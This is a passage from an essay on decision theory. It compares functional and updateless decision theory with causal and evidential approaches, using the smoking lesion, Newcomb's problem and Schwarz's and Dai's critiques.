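She smokes under all four rules if she knows her code, but only under the rules that intervene if she doesn't. Conditioning on "my algorithm outputs smoke" gives −64 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, as before. Intervening on the output leaves her probability for the lesion at 0.5, so smoking scores −40 and abstaining −50. Both results are the same whether she supposes her algorithm's output or her act. The difference matters in the last two rows, where an agent who intervenes on her algorithm's output can respond to a predictor in a way that a CDT agent can't.

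It is disputable whether Susan is entitled to make the cut when she doubts her type. She knows beforehand that after smoking she will think she has the lesion with probability 0.8, yet her calculation uses 0.5. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the scenarios an agent constructs for each option are tools for choosing, not predictions. Someone sympathetic to EDT will say that the calculation leaves out something she knows, while someone sympathetic to CDT will say that she can't change which program she was born with. This is the original dispute about smoking, now applied to her program, and it gives anyone who found EDT persuasive no new reason to change their mind.

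The cut doesn't remove every connection between the lesion and the output, because surgery deletes only the arrows that lead into a node. The sorter ran Susan's program before assigning it and used the output, so that arrow leads out of the output node and remains. If she holds fixed that she received this program, supposing that it outputs "smoke" still raises her probability for the lesion to 0.8, and she should abstain if she cares only about herself.

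The theory's answer therefore depends on having the right arrows. In Fiona's diagram for the lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares connect the output to the act but not to the cancer, because the cancer doesn't depend on what the decision function returns. That seems right, but they specified it by hand, much as in the five-line world program. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to work out such dependencies from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Soares and Fallenstein had explained why it is harder than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured, and decide what to do about programs that merely correlate with it. A lesion that makes people's programs tend to return "smoke" raises this last difficulty.

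### Schwarz's substitute

Schwarz refereed a version of *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He didn't see why functional decision theory (FDT) needs a mathematically impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the sort of person who would take a given option in the problem she faces. Mathematics doesn't settle whether that is true, since agents who would take the option and agents who wouldn't are both possible. Such agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz didn't think that mattered.

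He had several worries about impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If agents did the same, they could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty, and also that it would leave a million there. The resulting beliefs may not even obey the laws of probability, because the agent remains certain of axioms that rule the supposition out. He also asked whether Susan, when she supposes that her algorithm abstains here, should suppose that it still gives its usual answers to other problems. If not, she might abstain because of the benefits of some quite different choice.

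Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the difficulty as technical. They argued that mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions. This is reasonable, but nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so the example supports conditioning under uncertainty better than it supports Fiona's reasoning, in which she supposes an output that she is almost sure her function doesn't give.

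Schwarz's substitute, "I am the kind of agent who smokes", may bring back the news about Susan's type, depending on how she uses it. It contains the indexical that Christiano wanted to remove. If she conditions on it, the population statistics give −64 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, so she abstains. Knowing her code no longer helps. If her code returns "smoke", the kind of agent who abstains has different code, and supposing that she is such an agent means supposing that she belongs to a group with fewer carriers.

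Schwarz, however, had in mind a subjunctive supposition, about what would be the case if she were that kind of agent. The lesion came before her disposition to smoke and helped to cause it. On the natural reading, being disposed to abstain would not have changed whether she had the lesion, so smoking scores −40, abstaining scores −50, and she smokes. In Newcomb's problem, the disposition comes before the prediction and the predictor responds to it, so if she had been disposed to take one box, the million would probably have been there. Read this way, the substitute recommends both smoking and taking one box, without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz disagrees with the second recommendation because he thinks the rational choice is to take both boxes. He noted that the theory closely resembles earlier proposals by David Gauthier and by Justin Fisher, who called his "Disposition-Based Decision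 Theory".

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor bases its forecast on the function she really uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would still have to imagine that function returning something it doesn't return. This is a good objection if she imagines switching functions at the last moment, but it doesn't seem to apply if she supposes that she was a different kind of agent all along and that the predictor examined that agent.

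The substitute leaves out dependence that involves no causal connection. Suppose two strangers on opposite sides of the universe have independently arrived at the same decision procedure and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one of them had been the kind who cooperates, that would not have changed the other, so the substitute recommends defecting. FDT recommends cooperating, because in FDT we suppose a change in the function they both compute.

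Schwarz thinks that supposing a change in the whole function can also do harm. He imagines someone who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT tells him to have children, even though he already exists and could decline. A commenter objected that the father and grandfather must have reasoned the same way, which leads to a regress, and that no such line of ancestors could have started. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice to be only probably the same. None of this affects Susan, who has no distant twin, so she can smoke on either view. A defender of UDT has to use other problems to argue for the impossible supposition.

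### Conditionals or counterfactuals

Dai no longer presents UDT as a solution. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he was unsure whether it was on the right track. He listed seven problems he had been trying to solve before he largely stopped working on decision theory. One was whether to use logical conditionals or counterfactuals, how to define them, and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. Another was how people should reason about logical correlations without access to their own source code, which is Susan's position if she is human. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven, and most were "wide open". He recalled that UDT had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody yet knew how long the new problems would last.

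Two researchers replied with work in progress. One was working with Demski to build versions of UDT from logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. He said they too had run into the question of conditionals and counterfactuals. The other works on infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning when none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. She thought all seven problems reduced to two questions in that theory. She accepted that the old formalisations of UDT had failed, but believed progress since then supported the intuition behind it. Dai said he had not studied the details and still thought most of the problems were wide open.

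Later work has not converged on either method. The 2025 theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses evidential conditionals. Sjölander's 2026 paper uses interventions on the act of smoking instead of on an algorithm's output, so the lesion stays the same and nothing requires supposing a mathematical falsehood.
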